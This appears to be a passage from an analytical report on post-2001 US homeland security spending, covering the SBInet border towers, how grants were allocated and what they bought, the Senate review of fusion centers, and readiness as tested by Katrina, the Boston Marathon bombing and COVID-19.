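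The SBInet prototype was late and disappointing despite its fixed price, so a fixed price alone would not have made SBInet work. But the fixed price did limit what DHS paid Boeing to build the prototype.

The last problem was that steps were taken in the wrong order. In June 2008, four months before the formal tests of the individual components, Boeing began testing how they worked together and DHS ordered the system's installation at the two Arizona sites. Later tests found that the radars' circuit breakers kept tripping, workstations crashed and towers swayed too much in bad weather. In February 2009 a DHS review board postponed some of the installation until the programme had dealt with these and two other faults. The programme added a way to reset the radar's circuit breaker remotely, so that technicians did not have to visit the tower, but months later it had still not resolved the cause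 of the fault.

### The towers after SBInet

For the rest of the Arizona border, DHS planned to buy existing equipment suited to the terrain. The new plan had $242 million for fiscal 2012, according to a GAO summary in LexisNexis' *GAO on Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011). In *Border Security*, GAO questioned the analysis behind the choice of equipment. It later doubted the plan's ten-year cost estimate of $1.5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *CBP's New Arizona Border Technology Plan at Risk, GAO Warns*.

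Buying finished products seemed to reduce the price. CBP bought towers from an Israeli company and expected the programme to cost 75 percent less than planned. Mark Borkowski, who had run SBInet and by then headed CBP's technology purchasing, cautioned that the "jury is still out" on the final savings, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Says IFT Acquisition Savings Huge; GAO Warns Best Practices Lacking*.

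CBP has since moved further from the SBInet model. It chose three contractors instead of one for its current Integrated Surveillance Towers and began with orders worth $67.8 million out of a possible $1.8 billion, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Plans To Spend $1.8 Billion On New Border Surveillance Towers*. DHS's purchasing forecast *Consolidated Towers and Surveillance Equipment Delivery Order 2* (2026) specifies competition and a firm fixed price for the next order. These terms should shift more of the risk of cost overruns to suppliers and make it easier for CBP to drop a supplier that performs poorly.

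DHS is again planning a rapid expansion of its border surveillance towers, from 830 to 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of about $1 billion. Karen Gullo (2026), who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the expansion, cites a GAO report for these figures in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*. The towers are tied to both the politics and the hardware of the wider border build-up. *Trump administration’s $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (Santana, 2026) describes that build-up as a $46 billion "smart wall" of fencing, sensors and cameras.

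Better contracts do not guarantee that anyone will use the equipment well. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that CBP had added surveillance technology on the Canadian border but struggled to recruit the specialists who watch the video. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) investigated the deaths of migrants near surveillance towers on the Mexican border. It is journalism about particular failures, so it cannot show how often the towers work.

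Oversight of DHS purchasing may also be weakening. The trade site HSToday reports from GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) that some programmes lost as much as 20 percent of their staff and that DHS dissolved a key purchasing oversight office in October 2025. The assessment covers 27 major programmes, of which 19 had approved targets for cost, schedule and performance. DHS's whole portfolio of major purchases, which includes ships and aircraft as well as towers, will cost over $55 billion, at least $11 billion more than DHS first planned.

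### Which of the money was wasted

Some of Pearson's bill was the price of speed. Even a well-run agency would have spent a lot to find hotels at a few days' notice and assess most of the applicants in 13 weeks. Paying extra is reasonable if the time gained is worth it. The private guards stayed at their checkpoints until federal screeners replaced them, so a later deadline would not have left airports unguarded. An audit of the contract cannot settle whether replacing them was urgent enough to justify the price, because that was a judgment about security.

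TSA could have avoided much of the loss from poor management and still met the deadline. It could have asked for receipts, checked subcontractors and compared the cost of hotels with that of Pearson's own centres. A few dozen more contracting staff would have cost perhaps several million dollars a year. The $298 million in poorly documented costs is not a good estimate of the loss, because some of that money probably paid for real work and some of the well-documented costs may have been excessive.

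SBInet was partly a failed experiment, and stopping a failed experiment can be a success. DHS ended the programme after spending about $1 billion on it, when the full cost might have been $6 billion to $8 billion, and GAO called the decision "a prudent course of action". But DHS had been warned in February 2008, when it had spent much less and Boeing delivered a disappointing prototype. Orders that began later came to about $478 million, more than half of Boeing's total. A second attempt was defensible, since the agents who tried the new software preferred it to the prototype's. But DHS could have learned most of what it needed from that attempt by testing the components before ordering towers for two sites.

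## What homeland security grants paid for

DHS decided what to buy when it ordered SBInet, but with grants it left most of that choice to states and cities, and Congress had already settled much of how the money would be divided. Veronique de Rugy's *What Does Homeland Security Spending Buy?* (2004) traced the growth of the main grant programme for states from $97 million in fiscal 2001 to almost $2.1 billion in 2003. De Rugy, who worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that federal grants were a sensible way to pay for local services, but her figures came from official documents. By those figures, states could not absorb the money as fast as Washington provided it, and about three years after the attacks, $5.2 billion of the $6.3 billion in preparedness grants had still not been used.

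### How Congress divided the money

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money for state terrorism preparedness. Together with smaller shares for territories, the guarantees took about 40 percent of the total. DHS could choose how to divide the other 60 percent, and in the early years it did so by population. Neither part was based on where terrorists were likely to strike.

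In fiscal 2004 Wyoming received $37.74 per resident in state homeland security grants, Vermont $31.43, New York $5.41 and California $4.97. All four figures are within ten cents of what a state would get from a flat sum of about $16.7 million plus $4.50 per resident. So New York got nothing extra from these grants for having been the main target in 2001, although other programmes, including the Urban Areas Security Initiative (UASI), did give it more.

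Officials in small states argued that terrorists could strike anywhere and that their residents deserved the same protection as everyone else. A stronger argument would have been that a team that handles dangerous chemicals costs about as much in Wyoming as in California, so basic readiness costs more per resident in a small state. That would justify some minimum grant for each state, but its size should depend on what such a team costs. Congress instead set the minimum as a percentage of total funding, so growth in the total raised it from less than $1 million in 2001 to $15.5 million in 2003.

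De Rugy contrasted the formula with the judgment of insurers, who lose money if they misjudge risk. A company that supplies insurers with data asked five former FBI, CIA and Pentagon experts about terrorism and applied their answers to 300,000 potential targets. The company put New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco in the highest risk group. Only the District of Columbia was among both the ten places that did best from the grants and the ten most at risk.

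In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, recommended dividing the money by risk. The House of Representatives proposed cutting each state's minimum share to 0.25 percent, and the Senate proposed 0.55 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *National Economic Trends* (2006) noted that these figures closely matched the voting power of the smallest states. One seat is 0.23 percent of the House, and one representative and two senators make up 0.56 percent of Congress. Two numbers are not much evidence, but senators from small states would be expected to favor a higher minimum.

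The House and Senate could not agree on a new minimum, so each state's 0.75 percent guarantee stayed. Congress instead shrank the programme, moved money into others that had no state minimum, and had DHS distribute what was left after the guarantees according to risk. Grants to the smallest states fell from about $18 per resident in 2005 to about $13 in 2006. The Senate's lower minimum would have had roughly the same effect, but it would have required senators to vote to take a guarantee away from small states.

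### Whether the money followed risk or politics

Critics called the grants pork-barrel spending, meaning money that politicians send to particular places to win votes. Coats, Karahan and Tollison (2006), in *Terrorism and pork-barrel spending*, tested this with the 2004 grants to states and their cities. Grants per resident rose with electoral votes per resident, but as they recognised, the grant formula itself produced this link, so it is not proof that politics mattered. The formula gives every state a flat amount plus an amount that grows with population. Electoral votes follow the same pattern, because a state has one for each of its members of Congress, including its two senators. A state with few residents, such as Wyoming, therefore gets more of both per resident.

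One study found no relationship between the grants a state received and how close its 2000 presidential race had been, although a president hoping to win votes with the grants would start with the close states. Some of the variation in grants did follow airport traffic and population density, both plausible signs of vulnerability.

Prante and Bohara (2008), in *What Determines Homeland Security Spending?*, found that places with higher measured risk received more money from the state grants between 2004 and 2006, while political influence and party did not increase funding. They used revealed preference analysis, which infers what officials wanted from how they spent the money. According to a press summary, *Terrorism risk determines homeland security spending* (2008), the pattern was clearest for high-risk states.

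Gilliard-Matthews and Schneider (2010), in *Politics or Risks?*, reached the opposite conclusion about risk. They ran a separate regression for each year from 2003 to 2006 and found that states at higher risk received less funding per resident. The 2006 formula change did not reverse this. But like the other two teams, they found no sign of partisan favouritism.

Part of this disagreement may come from whether studies measure total grants or grants per resident. In fiscal 2004 California received about nine times as much as Wyoming in total, but only an eighth as much per resident. Since big states contain most of the likely targets, studies of totals will tend to find that money followed risk, and studies of grants per resident will tend to find the reverse. Totals make more sense for something like a bomb squad, which serves a whole state, while amounts per resident make more sense for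 something like protective masks.

A Purdue University dissertation, *Protecting only part of our homeland*, found that states that voted for the Democratic candidate in 2004 and states with more representatives received more funding. But a Republican administration had little obvious reason to favour Democratic-voting states, and several of them, such as New York and California, were also obvious terrorist targets. The studies suggest that the main problem with the early grants was a formula that Congress wrote to suit small states, and there is little evidence that the administration was rewarding its political allies.

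Officials also spread money thinly where no formula required it. DHS's inspector general found that the people awarding port security grants wanted to spend everything available and reach as many applicants as possible, according to de Rugy. A remote port that received fewer than 20 ships a year got $180,000. Over two rounds, $32.4 million (about 9 percent of the money) went to 155 private projects that the department's reviewers had ranked below average or worse. In one of those rounds, 54 highly ranked projects got nothing.

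Open favouritism came much later, in 2025, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that runs the grants, cut awards to states that it considered uncooperative on immigration enforcement. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit to protect critical Homeland Security funding* (2025) puts the plaintiffs' loss at $242 million, or 49 percent of what FEMA had said they would get. Minnesota was one of the plaintiffs and so has an interest in the figure, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports a similar one, more than $233 million.

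A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the cuts were unlawful. She wrote that they seemed to rest on "political whims", as Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Unlawfully Froze Funds for Sanctuary States, Judge Says* (2025) reports. According to Courthouse News Service, FEMA had neither defined a "sanctuary jurisdiction" nor explained how it had changed its calculations. The case is a problem for people who wanted to replace the old formula with a judgment of risk. The formula was crude, but anyone could check it, and it left an administration little room to punish a state. Officials who divide money by risk need to explain how they judged it.

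### The National Asset Database

To judge risk, DHS also needed to know what there was to protect. In 2003 it listed 160 critical sites that needed extra security during the invasion of Iraq. Congress pressed for a ranked national list, and DHS expanded its own to 1,849 sites. It then asked the states twice for more, and by January 2006 its National Asset Database had 77,069 entries.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) describes what states submitted to the database, including a petting zoo, a bean festival, a flea market, a casket company, 718 mortuaries and the beach at the end of a street. Indiana had more entries than any other state, and 50 percent more than New York.

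| Category | Higher count | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | Indiana, 8,591 | New York, 5,687 |
| Tall buildings | Indiana, 41 | Illinois, 28 |
| Schools | Virginia, 2,126 | Eight states or territories, none |
| Information technology sites | New Mexico, 553 | Virginia, 68 (the next highest) |
| Urban rail | New York, 739 stations | California, one entry for the whole Bay Area system |
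| National monuments and icons | Washington state, 65 | Washington, D.C., 37 |

Indiana's officials had submitted 5,456 public health sites, including 417 nursing homes. Without those, the state would have had 3,135 entries, slightly fewer than California. The officials probably did not think Indiana was in more danger than New York.

The DHS Office of Inspector General blamed weak guidance. In its first request, in 2003, DHS asked states to consider anything whose loss would be catastrophic and named some types of facility, but gave little other guidance. Several state officials were surprised to learn years later that DHS had put the results in a database, and one wanted all of them deleted. In its second request, in July 2004, DHS gave thresholds, such as a capacity of more than 225,000 barrels a day for refineries. But it kept its criteria loose to encourage submissions, gave states less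 than three months, and accepted everything they sent. Only two of 56 states and territories met the deadline. Of the 3,773 malls in the database, 399 met the department's size threshold.

DHS replied that its critics had misunderstood the database. According to *Critical Infrastructure*, a Congressional Research Service review (Moteff 2007), the department described it as an inventory from which it would draw shorter lists of critical sites. One official compared it to a phone book. DHS had already identified about 600 sites as critical to the nation, and he said that none of them was a petting zoo. He also said that if al-Qaeda attacked a dozen convenience stores across the country, the department would need to know where the others were.

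The database was also poor as a full inventory, which is a normal starting point for choosing what matters. It contained 127 of the country's roughly 167,000 petrol stations, so it would have been almost useless after an attack on petrol stations. Moteff also pointed out that nobody needs a station's address to conclude that the country could manage without it. Congress gave the database $20 million in fiscal 2006, and DHS had to check and update the trivial entries along with the important ones.

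DHS's denial that the list drove grants was better supported. The exception was a programme to protect the areas around critical sites, which had started from the list of 1,849. For the 2006 grants, the department's grants office said it had assessed more than 120,000 sites, far more than the database held, so it must have used other information as well. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the grants office was consulting the database more than before, but there is no evidence that the nursing homes brought Indiana much grant money. In 2007 the House passed a bill that would have required DHS to keep a separate list of the sites most at risk and delete entries that it could not verify or that did not meet its guidelines.

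### What cities bought with UASI money

UASI had no state minimum, because Congress meant it for the cities in most danger. In *Safety at Any Price* (2012), Senator Tom Coburn argued that it had become another way for members of Congress to send federal money home. The programme began with seven cities in 2003, grew to as many as 64, and shrank to 31 in 2012. By then it had awarded $7.1 billion. Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican and one of the Senate's fiercest critics of federal spending, called the national debt "the new red menace" in the report's opening letter.

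UASI looks better in Coburn's own table of awards than in his argument. New York City received $1.4 billion, a fifth of the total, and together with Los Angeles, Washington, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area it received nearly half. Those five include all four places that the insurers' experts had put in the highest risk group. Adding cities won the programme more supporters in Congress but diverted rather little of its money. Coburn named seven cities, including Toledo and Baton Rouge, that few people would think of as terrorist targets and that were lobbying to get their money back. Together they had received $99 million, or 1.4 percent of the total.

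Coburn said he had examined 15 cities in detail, though his description of his methods lists 18 urban areas. He chose them to cover a range of places and award sizes, but left out New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Excluding the Washington region, the areas he chose had received only about a tenth of UASI money. His best-known examples, some from outside the sample, are therefore weak evidence of how the typical dollar was spent.

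| Buyer | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County, Illinois | A video surveillance network that failed | $45 million |
| Columbus, Ohio | An underwater robot | $98,000 |
| Peoria, Arizona | Bollards and cameras at a baseball training complex | $90,000 |
| Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | Loudspeakers that disperse crowds with painfully loud sound | $88,000 |
| Oxnard and Thousand Oaks, California | Alarms and cameras for a theatre and arts centre | $75,000 |

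Most of the attention went to purchases that sounded silly, such as the last four items in the table. Those four add up to $351,000, less than 1 percent of what Cook County spent on its failed network. Equipment that sounds sensible can waste far more money if it doesn't work.

The most famous example is an armoured vehicle for Keene, New Hampshire, a city of 23,000 people and 40 police officers. Keene told DHS that it needed the vehicle to patrol events such as its annual pumpkin festival. Coburn wrote that UASI paid for it, but his table lists no urban area in New Hampshire, so the money probably came from another homeland security grant. The example still supports his point about priorities, because Keene had reported one homicide in two years.

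De Rugy had collected similar cases from other grant programmes eight years earlier. A town of 1,570 people in Alaska received $557,400 for rescue and communications equipment. A fire department in Michigan spent $98,000 on training courses that nobody attended. The District of Columbia, which was certainly at risk, put $100,000 into the mayor's summer jobs programme and used other grant money to start a computerised towing system that he had been promising for three years. Senator Kent Conrad described similar label-driven budgeting, saying he had heard from individual departments that proposals which had failed before "sailed through" once somebody called them homeland security.

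Hardly any of this broke the rules, as Coburn acknowledged. DHS had defended or even promoted some of the purchases that newspapers mocked, including 13 snow-cone machines in Michigan. Audits that de Rugy reviewed found no systematic fraud. The rules allowed almost anything with a broad connection to preventing terrorism, and FEMA issued no preparedness goals to guide UASI purchases until the programme was about nine years old. In 2012 DHS's inspector general found that FEMA gave states new money without a system for checking whether earlier grants had improved their capabilities. A city that asked for a robot was following its incentives, and nobody at FEMA could tell it which gap in the country's defences to fill instead.

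### The Senate investigation of fusion centers

Fusion centers were meant to fix a widely recognized problem, that federal agencies and local police had often failed to share information before September 11. The centers would pass national intelligence to local police and analyse suspicious activity that the police reported. States and cities own and run them, and the federal government helps with grants, staff and training.

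The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining what the federal government got for this spending. Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Coburn was its senior Republican, so critics could not easily dismiss the inquiry as partisan. The subcommittee published its findings in October 2012, two months before Coburn's report on UASI.

The investigators read all 610 reports that DHS staff at the centers drafted for federal agencies over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS never published 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports it did publish, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot.

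DHS could not say what the fusion centers had cost. Its estimates of federal support between 2003 and 2011 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, almost a fivefold difference. States received the money through general grants and did not have to report their fusion center spending separately. In Canada, by contrast, the Treasury Board Secretariat could later reconstruct most of its missing figures. The investigators also faulted DHS for never fully assessing what taxpayers had received, in a passage that emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012) quotes.

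DHS called the Senate subcommittee's investigation of fusion centers outdated and inaccurate and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The leaders of the full homeland security committee also rejected the subcommittee's conclusions. The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* quotes their statement that fusion centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

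The complaint about the drafts' age was partly fair, since they were at least two years old when the investigators published, and a new network may improve quickly. DHS was also right that the investigators had measured only one direction of a two-way exchange. A center that mostly gave local police information the FBI already had might have been valuable even if it sent little of interest to Washington.

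The claim that fusion centers helped with recent terrorism cases is harder to assess, because helping with a case can mean many things. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reports that DHS officials credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. But an intercepted email first revealed the plot. A fusion center may have helped the FBI check names and records afterwards, which is useful work, though the police could have done much of it by telephone.

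Emptywheel, a national security blog, questioned whether investigators should judge the centers by how many terrorists they found. There were few to find. Mueller and Stewart's 54 known cases over twelve years average between four and five a year nationwide. Spread across more than 70 centers, that is about one case in each center's area every 15 years, so a single center that has found none may be doing its job well. The network as a whole did poorly to find none of about five cases in 13 months, but five cases are too few to show that it could never find one.

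If the average fusion center will see a terrorist case once in 15 years, its analysts will spend nearly all their time on other work, and the case for paying them has to include that work. Later reviews did not settle how much it was worth. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee judged the network of centers more favourably in 2013, but they too wanted better measures of its results. GAO reported in 2014 that FEMA still could not reliably say how much grant money states were spending on the centers.

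### When a second use is worth paying for

The drift towards ordinary crime and disasters was predictable, because police chiefs deal with burglaries every day and may never face a terrorist plot, and their own cities pay part of the bill. In many cases the drift was also sensible. Firefighters who wear their chemical suits at fuel spills will know how to put them on after an attack. By contrast, the item on de Rugy's list most specific to counterterrorism, a $63,000 decontamination unit in rural Washington state, was sitting in a warehouse because there was no hazardous materials team to use it. The robot in Columbus was also a sensible purchase, because local officials wanted it for underwater rescues, which are needed more often in Ohio than a response to a terrorist attack.

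Dual use becomes harmful mission creep when the terrorist threat justifies the size of a budget but the money is spent on something else. Coburn found that UASI money paid for new office computers and overtime for police and firefighters. Some of the overtime may have been for guarding likely targets during alerts. But cities pay for overtime and computers anyway, so the grants probably paid for little that cities would not have bought themselves, and part of the money relieved local budgets.

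The formulas also make less sense once the purpose changes. If a grant is really for floods and burglaries, the government should divide it according to where they occur. Dividing it by terrorism risk would give New York a fifth of the money for reasons that have little to do with either. De Rugy went further and argued that states should pay for their own police, fire crews and bridges, because their own residents get most of the benefit. That argument is persuasive for routine policing, but less so for a disaster that overwhelms one state and brings in crews from its neighbours, since a state has little reason to buy equipment for another state's emergency.

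A programme defended for its second use should meet the usual standard for that use. If a fusion center is defended as a way to reduce crime, it should reduce crime at least as much as spending the same money on patrols would. The studies of Washington and London gave reasonable estimates of how much crime falls when a city puts more police on the streets. A fusion center may well do as much, since a good analyst can save many officers a wasted trip, but neither the Senate investigators nor DHS made that comparison.

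Unlike rescue equipment, surveillance can harm people when it is put to a second use. According to Security Magazine, one fusion center wrote a report about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others reported on citizens who had spoken at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. A video that UASI paid for in Jacksonville, Florida, told residents to look out for people of "average or above average intelligence", a description that fits most of the population. It also told them to look out for people who had begun to pray more often, which encouraged them to report their neighbours for practising a religion.

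Pittsburgh's police used their loudspeakers on protesters at the 2009 G20 summit, and one bystander suffered permanent hearing loss, according to Coburn. Neither the budget figures nor Mueller and Stewart's break-even thresholds include such harms, which fall mostly on people who had no say in the purchase.

People may accept that the government collects a good deal of information about them if it might prevent another September 11, but this does not mean they have agreed to the same collection to catch car thieves. Although a rescue team can use all its terrorism-response equipment for floods, a fusion center that turns to ordinary crime should have to justify its powers again under the rules for ordinary policing.

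## How much capability lasted

A chemical suit bought with a homeland security grant is useful only if firefighters still know how to wear it and someone has replaced the filters. Evidence on how much of the new equipment and training lasted comes partly from grant recipients' ratings of their own readiness and partly from a few large emergencies in which they had to use both.

### How states rated themselves

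FEMA requires each state and large urban area to identify its most serious threats and set its own targets, such as the number of casualties its hospitals should be able to treat. Each then scores itself against those targets from one to five, with separate scores for planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. FEMA combines the results in a yearly national report.

Matt Mayer, a former DHS official at the conservative Heritage Foundation, showed senators how little these scores meant. In *Are We Prepared?*, Mayer (2013) reported that the average score across all capabilities fell from 62 percent in 2012 to 43 percent in 2013, and that no capability improved, despite another year of grants. Taken literally, the figures implied that $40 billion had bought 43 percent of full preparedness and that the rest would take another 41 years, which Mayer called "pure fantasy". The scores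 probably fell because FEMA introduced its current way of setting targets in 2012. A state can lower its score by raising its target, or raise its score by lowering its target, without any change in its actual capability.

Auditors could not establish whether states had finished the projects they started. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Requirements for Reporting Homeland Security Grant Program* (2012), the DHS Office of Inspector General audit behind its criticism of FEMA that year, reviewed three years of applications from Nevada, New York, Tennessee and Texas. Each application could list up to 15 projects with up to ten milestones each. Most projects continued from year to year, and 40 of the 49 in the 2007 applications had also appeared in 2006. But states renamed projects, changed the milestones and did not report whether they had met the previous year's. The officials who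 scored the applications saw only the current year's. FEMA could therefore approve a third year of money for a radio network without knowing what had been built with the first two years' funding.

State officials replied that FEMA's guidance and the national priorities kept changing. They were also applying for each new grant while still spending two or three earlier ones, so they often had no final results to report. But FEMA could have asked them to report progress on the old milestones.

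In 2009 FEMA's deputy administrator for preparedness told a House committee that the agency could count the equipment it had paid for and answer "intuitively" how prepared the country was, but that this was not enough. FEMA had never asked recipients to measure outcomes. GAO's *Urban Area Security Initiative* (2009) found that FEMA had no measure of whether regional cooperation, a main aim of the roughly $5 billion UASI programme, was making cities better prepared. FEMA had also promised a plan for comparing the cost of its 2003 to 2007 grants with the capability they bought, but a White House progress list from 2008 marks the plan as not completed. Congress then asked outside experts to help, and the National Academy of Public Administration's *Improving the National Preparedness System* concluded that the outcomes of these grants were hard to measure.

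The National UASI Association, a lobbying group set up by grant recipients, published a study concluding that the programme was effective. Its evidence included that 67 percent of the funded areas had spent money on protecting critical infrastructure and that the number of urban search-and-rescue teams had grown dramatically since 2001. The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site, objected that spending money on infrastructure does not show that it is any safer, and that the study did not work out how many of the rescue teams UASI had paid for. The study also did not compare funded areas with unfunded ones. Heritage had an interest in the dispute because it wanted to narrow the grants, but these objections hold regardless.

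The San Francisco region used a somewhat better method. Bay Area UASI (2012) compared the region's capability assessments from 2009 and 2011, a period in which the region spent $52 million of UASI money. Both assessments used the same list of capabilities, which makes the direction of change easier to see. But the region was still assessing itself, and the comparison could not separate the effect of UASI money from that of other grants and local budgets.

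### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast less than four years after the September 11 attacks. States had been slow to spend their grants, so much of what they planned to buy was probably not yet in use. The storm is therefore a better test of federal planning and organisation than of the equipment that states eventually bought.

Communications failed first in Hurricane Katrina. Many states were using grants to connect the separate radio systems of police, fire and ambulance services. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* found that the biggest communications problem was equipment that did not work at all. Connecting radio systems does not help when a storm has knocked them out. Mississippi's emergency agency had prepared for this by giving satellite phones to all its field staff.

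Medical coordination was also poor. The government sent medical teams in reaction to events and had positioned too few supplies before the storm. Senior federal health officials and the managers of the National Disaster Medical System, which sends doctors and nurses to disasters, disagreed about who controlled the system.

A planning exercise creates capability only if someone acts on the results. Before Hurricane Katrina, an exercise called Hurricane Pam had worked through a similar storm hitting New Orleans. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that the exercise had anticipated many of the problems that later occurred, but that FEMA's leaders failed to arrange transport contracts, put communications equipment in place or train staff for the work. More than 15 percent of FEMA's posts had been vacant for over a year.

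Rescue went much better, mostly thanks to organisations older than the homeland security surge. Of about 60,000 people rescued, the Coast Guard saved 33,000. Louisiana's wildlife and fisheries department saved another 21,000 with help from out-of-state agencies, which came through a mutual-aid agreement between states that dates from the 1990s. The New Orleans fire department had no boats and the police had five, because the city had repeatedly refused to pay for more. The Louisiana National Guard kept many of its boats at a low-lying barracks that flooded.

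Many people blamed the focus on terrorism. According to History News Network, David Liebersbach, president of the state emergency managers' association, had warned a House committee four months before the storm that this focus could "severely hamper" the response to natural disasters. WUSF (2006) reported that DHS's inspector general, Richard Skinner, later reached much the same conclusion. An essay published by the SSRC, a social science research body, argued that the new priorities had also weakened the country's defences against future terrorist attacks.

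The focus on terrorism cannot fully explain the poor response to the hurricane, because the Senate committee found that FEMA had never been prepared for a catastrophe of this size, even before 2001. The grants could also pay for equipment that was useful for more than counterterrorism. But the essay's point about terrorism is still strong, because a very large attack on New Orleans would have required much the same evacuation, medical care and communications as the hurricane did, and four years of counterterrorism spending had not enabled the government to provide them.

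### The Boston Marathon bombing, 2013

The two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people at the scene and injured 264. Ambulances took all the critically injured to hospital within 50 minutes, and everyone who reached a hospital survived, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). DHS's *Boston One Year Later* puts federal homeland security grants to the Boston area since 2002 at nearly $370 million. Several, but not all, of the measures that worked can be traced to federal money.

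| Capability | Who paid for it or ran it | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio network linking ambulance services | Justice Department, then UASI | Boston's ambulance service used it to call in 73 more ambulances from nine companies |
| Medical Intelligence Center | The city, partly with UASI money | Hospitals and emergency services used it to share information |
| Urban Shield, a yearly 24-hour exercise | UASI | Many agencies said it had directly prepared them |
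| Staff trained to manage radio channels | Federal communications grants and training | Local services could talk to one another, but some federal agents could not reach them |
| 26 medical tents along the course | Race organisers, with public agencies and volunteers | Staff at the finish line switched at once from runners to bomb victims |

APCO International (2013) is the source for the funding of the ambulance radio network, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, describes the communications training.

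The Boston Public Health Commission's *2013 Boston Marathon ESF-8 Health & Medical Operations* credits years of joint planning for the survival of everyone taken to hospital. Richard Serino, then FEMA's deputy administrator and previously head of Boston's ambulance service, told senators that the response showed ten years of significant national progress (Serino 2013). He therefore knew the subject well and had reason to be proud of both organisations.

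But Boston also had advantages that owed little to counterterrorism grants. The bombs exploded near a tent full of doctors and nurses. The organisers had expanded medical care along the course because hot weather had strained it the year before. The race takes place on a public holiday, when hospitals schedule fewer operations, and the city has several large hospitals to share the patients.

If a life is worth $7 million, the highest of the usual values that Mueller and Stewart cite, the $370 million in grants equals roughly 53 lives. Ambulances carried 60 critical patients. The grants would have paid for themselves that afternoon only if nearly all of those patients would otherwise have died, which is very unlikely because so much medical help was already there. The case for the spending also has to include its value in other emergencies and any value it had in preventing attacks.

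The response also had failures. The mobile phone network was congested for four hours, and many responders had never activated the service that gives emergency calls priority. The city's main emergency operations centre was closed when the bombs went off and took half an hour to open. Commanders set up in a hotel with too few phones and electrical sockets. Planners had begun work several years earlier on temporary shelters for runners stranded on the course but never finished the plans, and the shelters were locked and unstaffed.

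The worst problems came four days later, during the search for the second bomber in the suburb of Watertown. More than 2,500 police officers gathered there, many without being asked, and nobody was assigned to manage them. One officer mistakenly shot at an unmarked police truck. When another fired without authority at the boat where the suspect was hiding, many others joined in, thinking the suspect was shooting at them. The Urban Shield exercise had covered command centres and the arrival of outside police teams. The teams that Boston and Watertown had requested fit in well, but the exercise had not prepared commanders for officers who turned up uninvited.

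The agencies that responded to the bombing led the Massachusetts review themselves, with help from a contractor that interviewed more than 150 people. The agencies were candid about what went wrong, but they did not examine intelligence sharing, so the review does not help in judging fusion centers.

### COVID-19 and the national stockpile

The anthrax letters of 2001 also led Congress to spend more on public health. Federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments reached about $940 million in fiscal 2002, and a separate programme for hospitals reached about $515 million the next year. By 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, the two had shrunk to about $675 million and $275 million. After inflation, health departments were getting half as much as in 2002.

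The Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies, had run down in a similar way. The government sent out about 85 million N95 masks from it during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the health department estimated that the stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. About 2,000 of its ventilators were also unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous year.

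The stockpile's managers had spent much of their budget on vaccines and drugs against anthrax and smallpox. That choice was more defensible than it looked in 2020, because hospitals buy their own masks in normal times, while almost no one but governments buys smallpox vaccine. But hospitals kept few spare masks, and suppliers ran out when every country wanted them at once.

Public laboratories were in better condition but could not do much at first. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had built a network of them to test for anthrax and other dangerous agents, and in February 2020 it sent them test kits for the new virus. The staff and machines were ready, but most laboratories found that one component of the kit was unreliable. They all depended on the CDC's test because federal rules kept them from using their own until the end of the month.

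As with Katrina, an exercise had revealed the problems beforehand. In 2019 the health department rehearsed an influenza pandemic, called Crimson Contagion, and found that supplies would run short and that officials were confused about who was in charge. A few months was probably too little time to rebuild the stockpile, but it was enough to decide who would lead.

The best result came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which Congress created in 2006 to develop medical defences against attacks and pandemics. It had scientists, contracting staff and experience of working with vaccine companies, and it placed many of the early contracts for COVID-19 vaccines. Unlike a stockpile of anthrax vaccine, its staff and contracts were not tied to one disease, so it could work on a new one.

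### Why seed money became permanent

Stockpiled masks expire, trained people change jobs and radios need new software, but Congress meant UASI grants to be start-up money. Officials in San Diego told Coburn's staff that the grants were "seed money" and that everyone knew they would not last forever. By then San Diego had received a grant every year since the programme began, totalling $134 million.

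Little forced the grants to end. Mayer argued that the government's original list of target capabilities could have shown what each place needed, what that would cost and when federal funding should stop. But new appointees at DHS kept rewriting the list and the goals around it, and nobody independently audited what states and cities already had. Without an agreed end point, a city that started paying for its own bomb squad would just have given up federal money.

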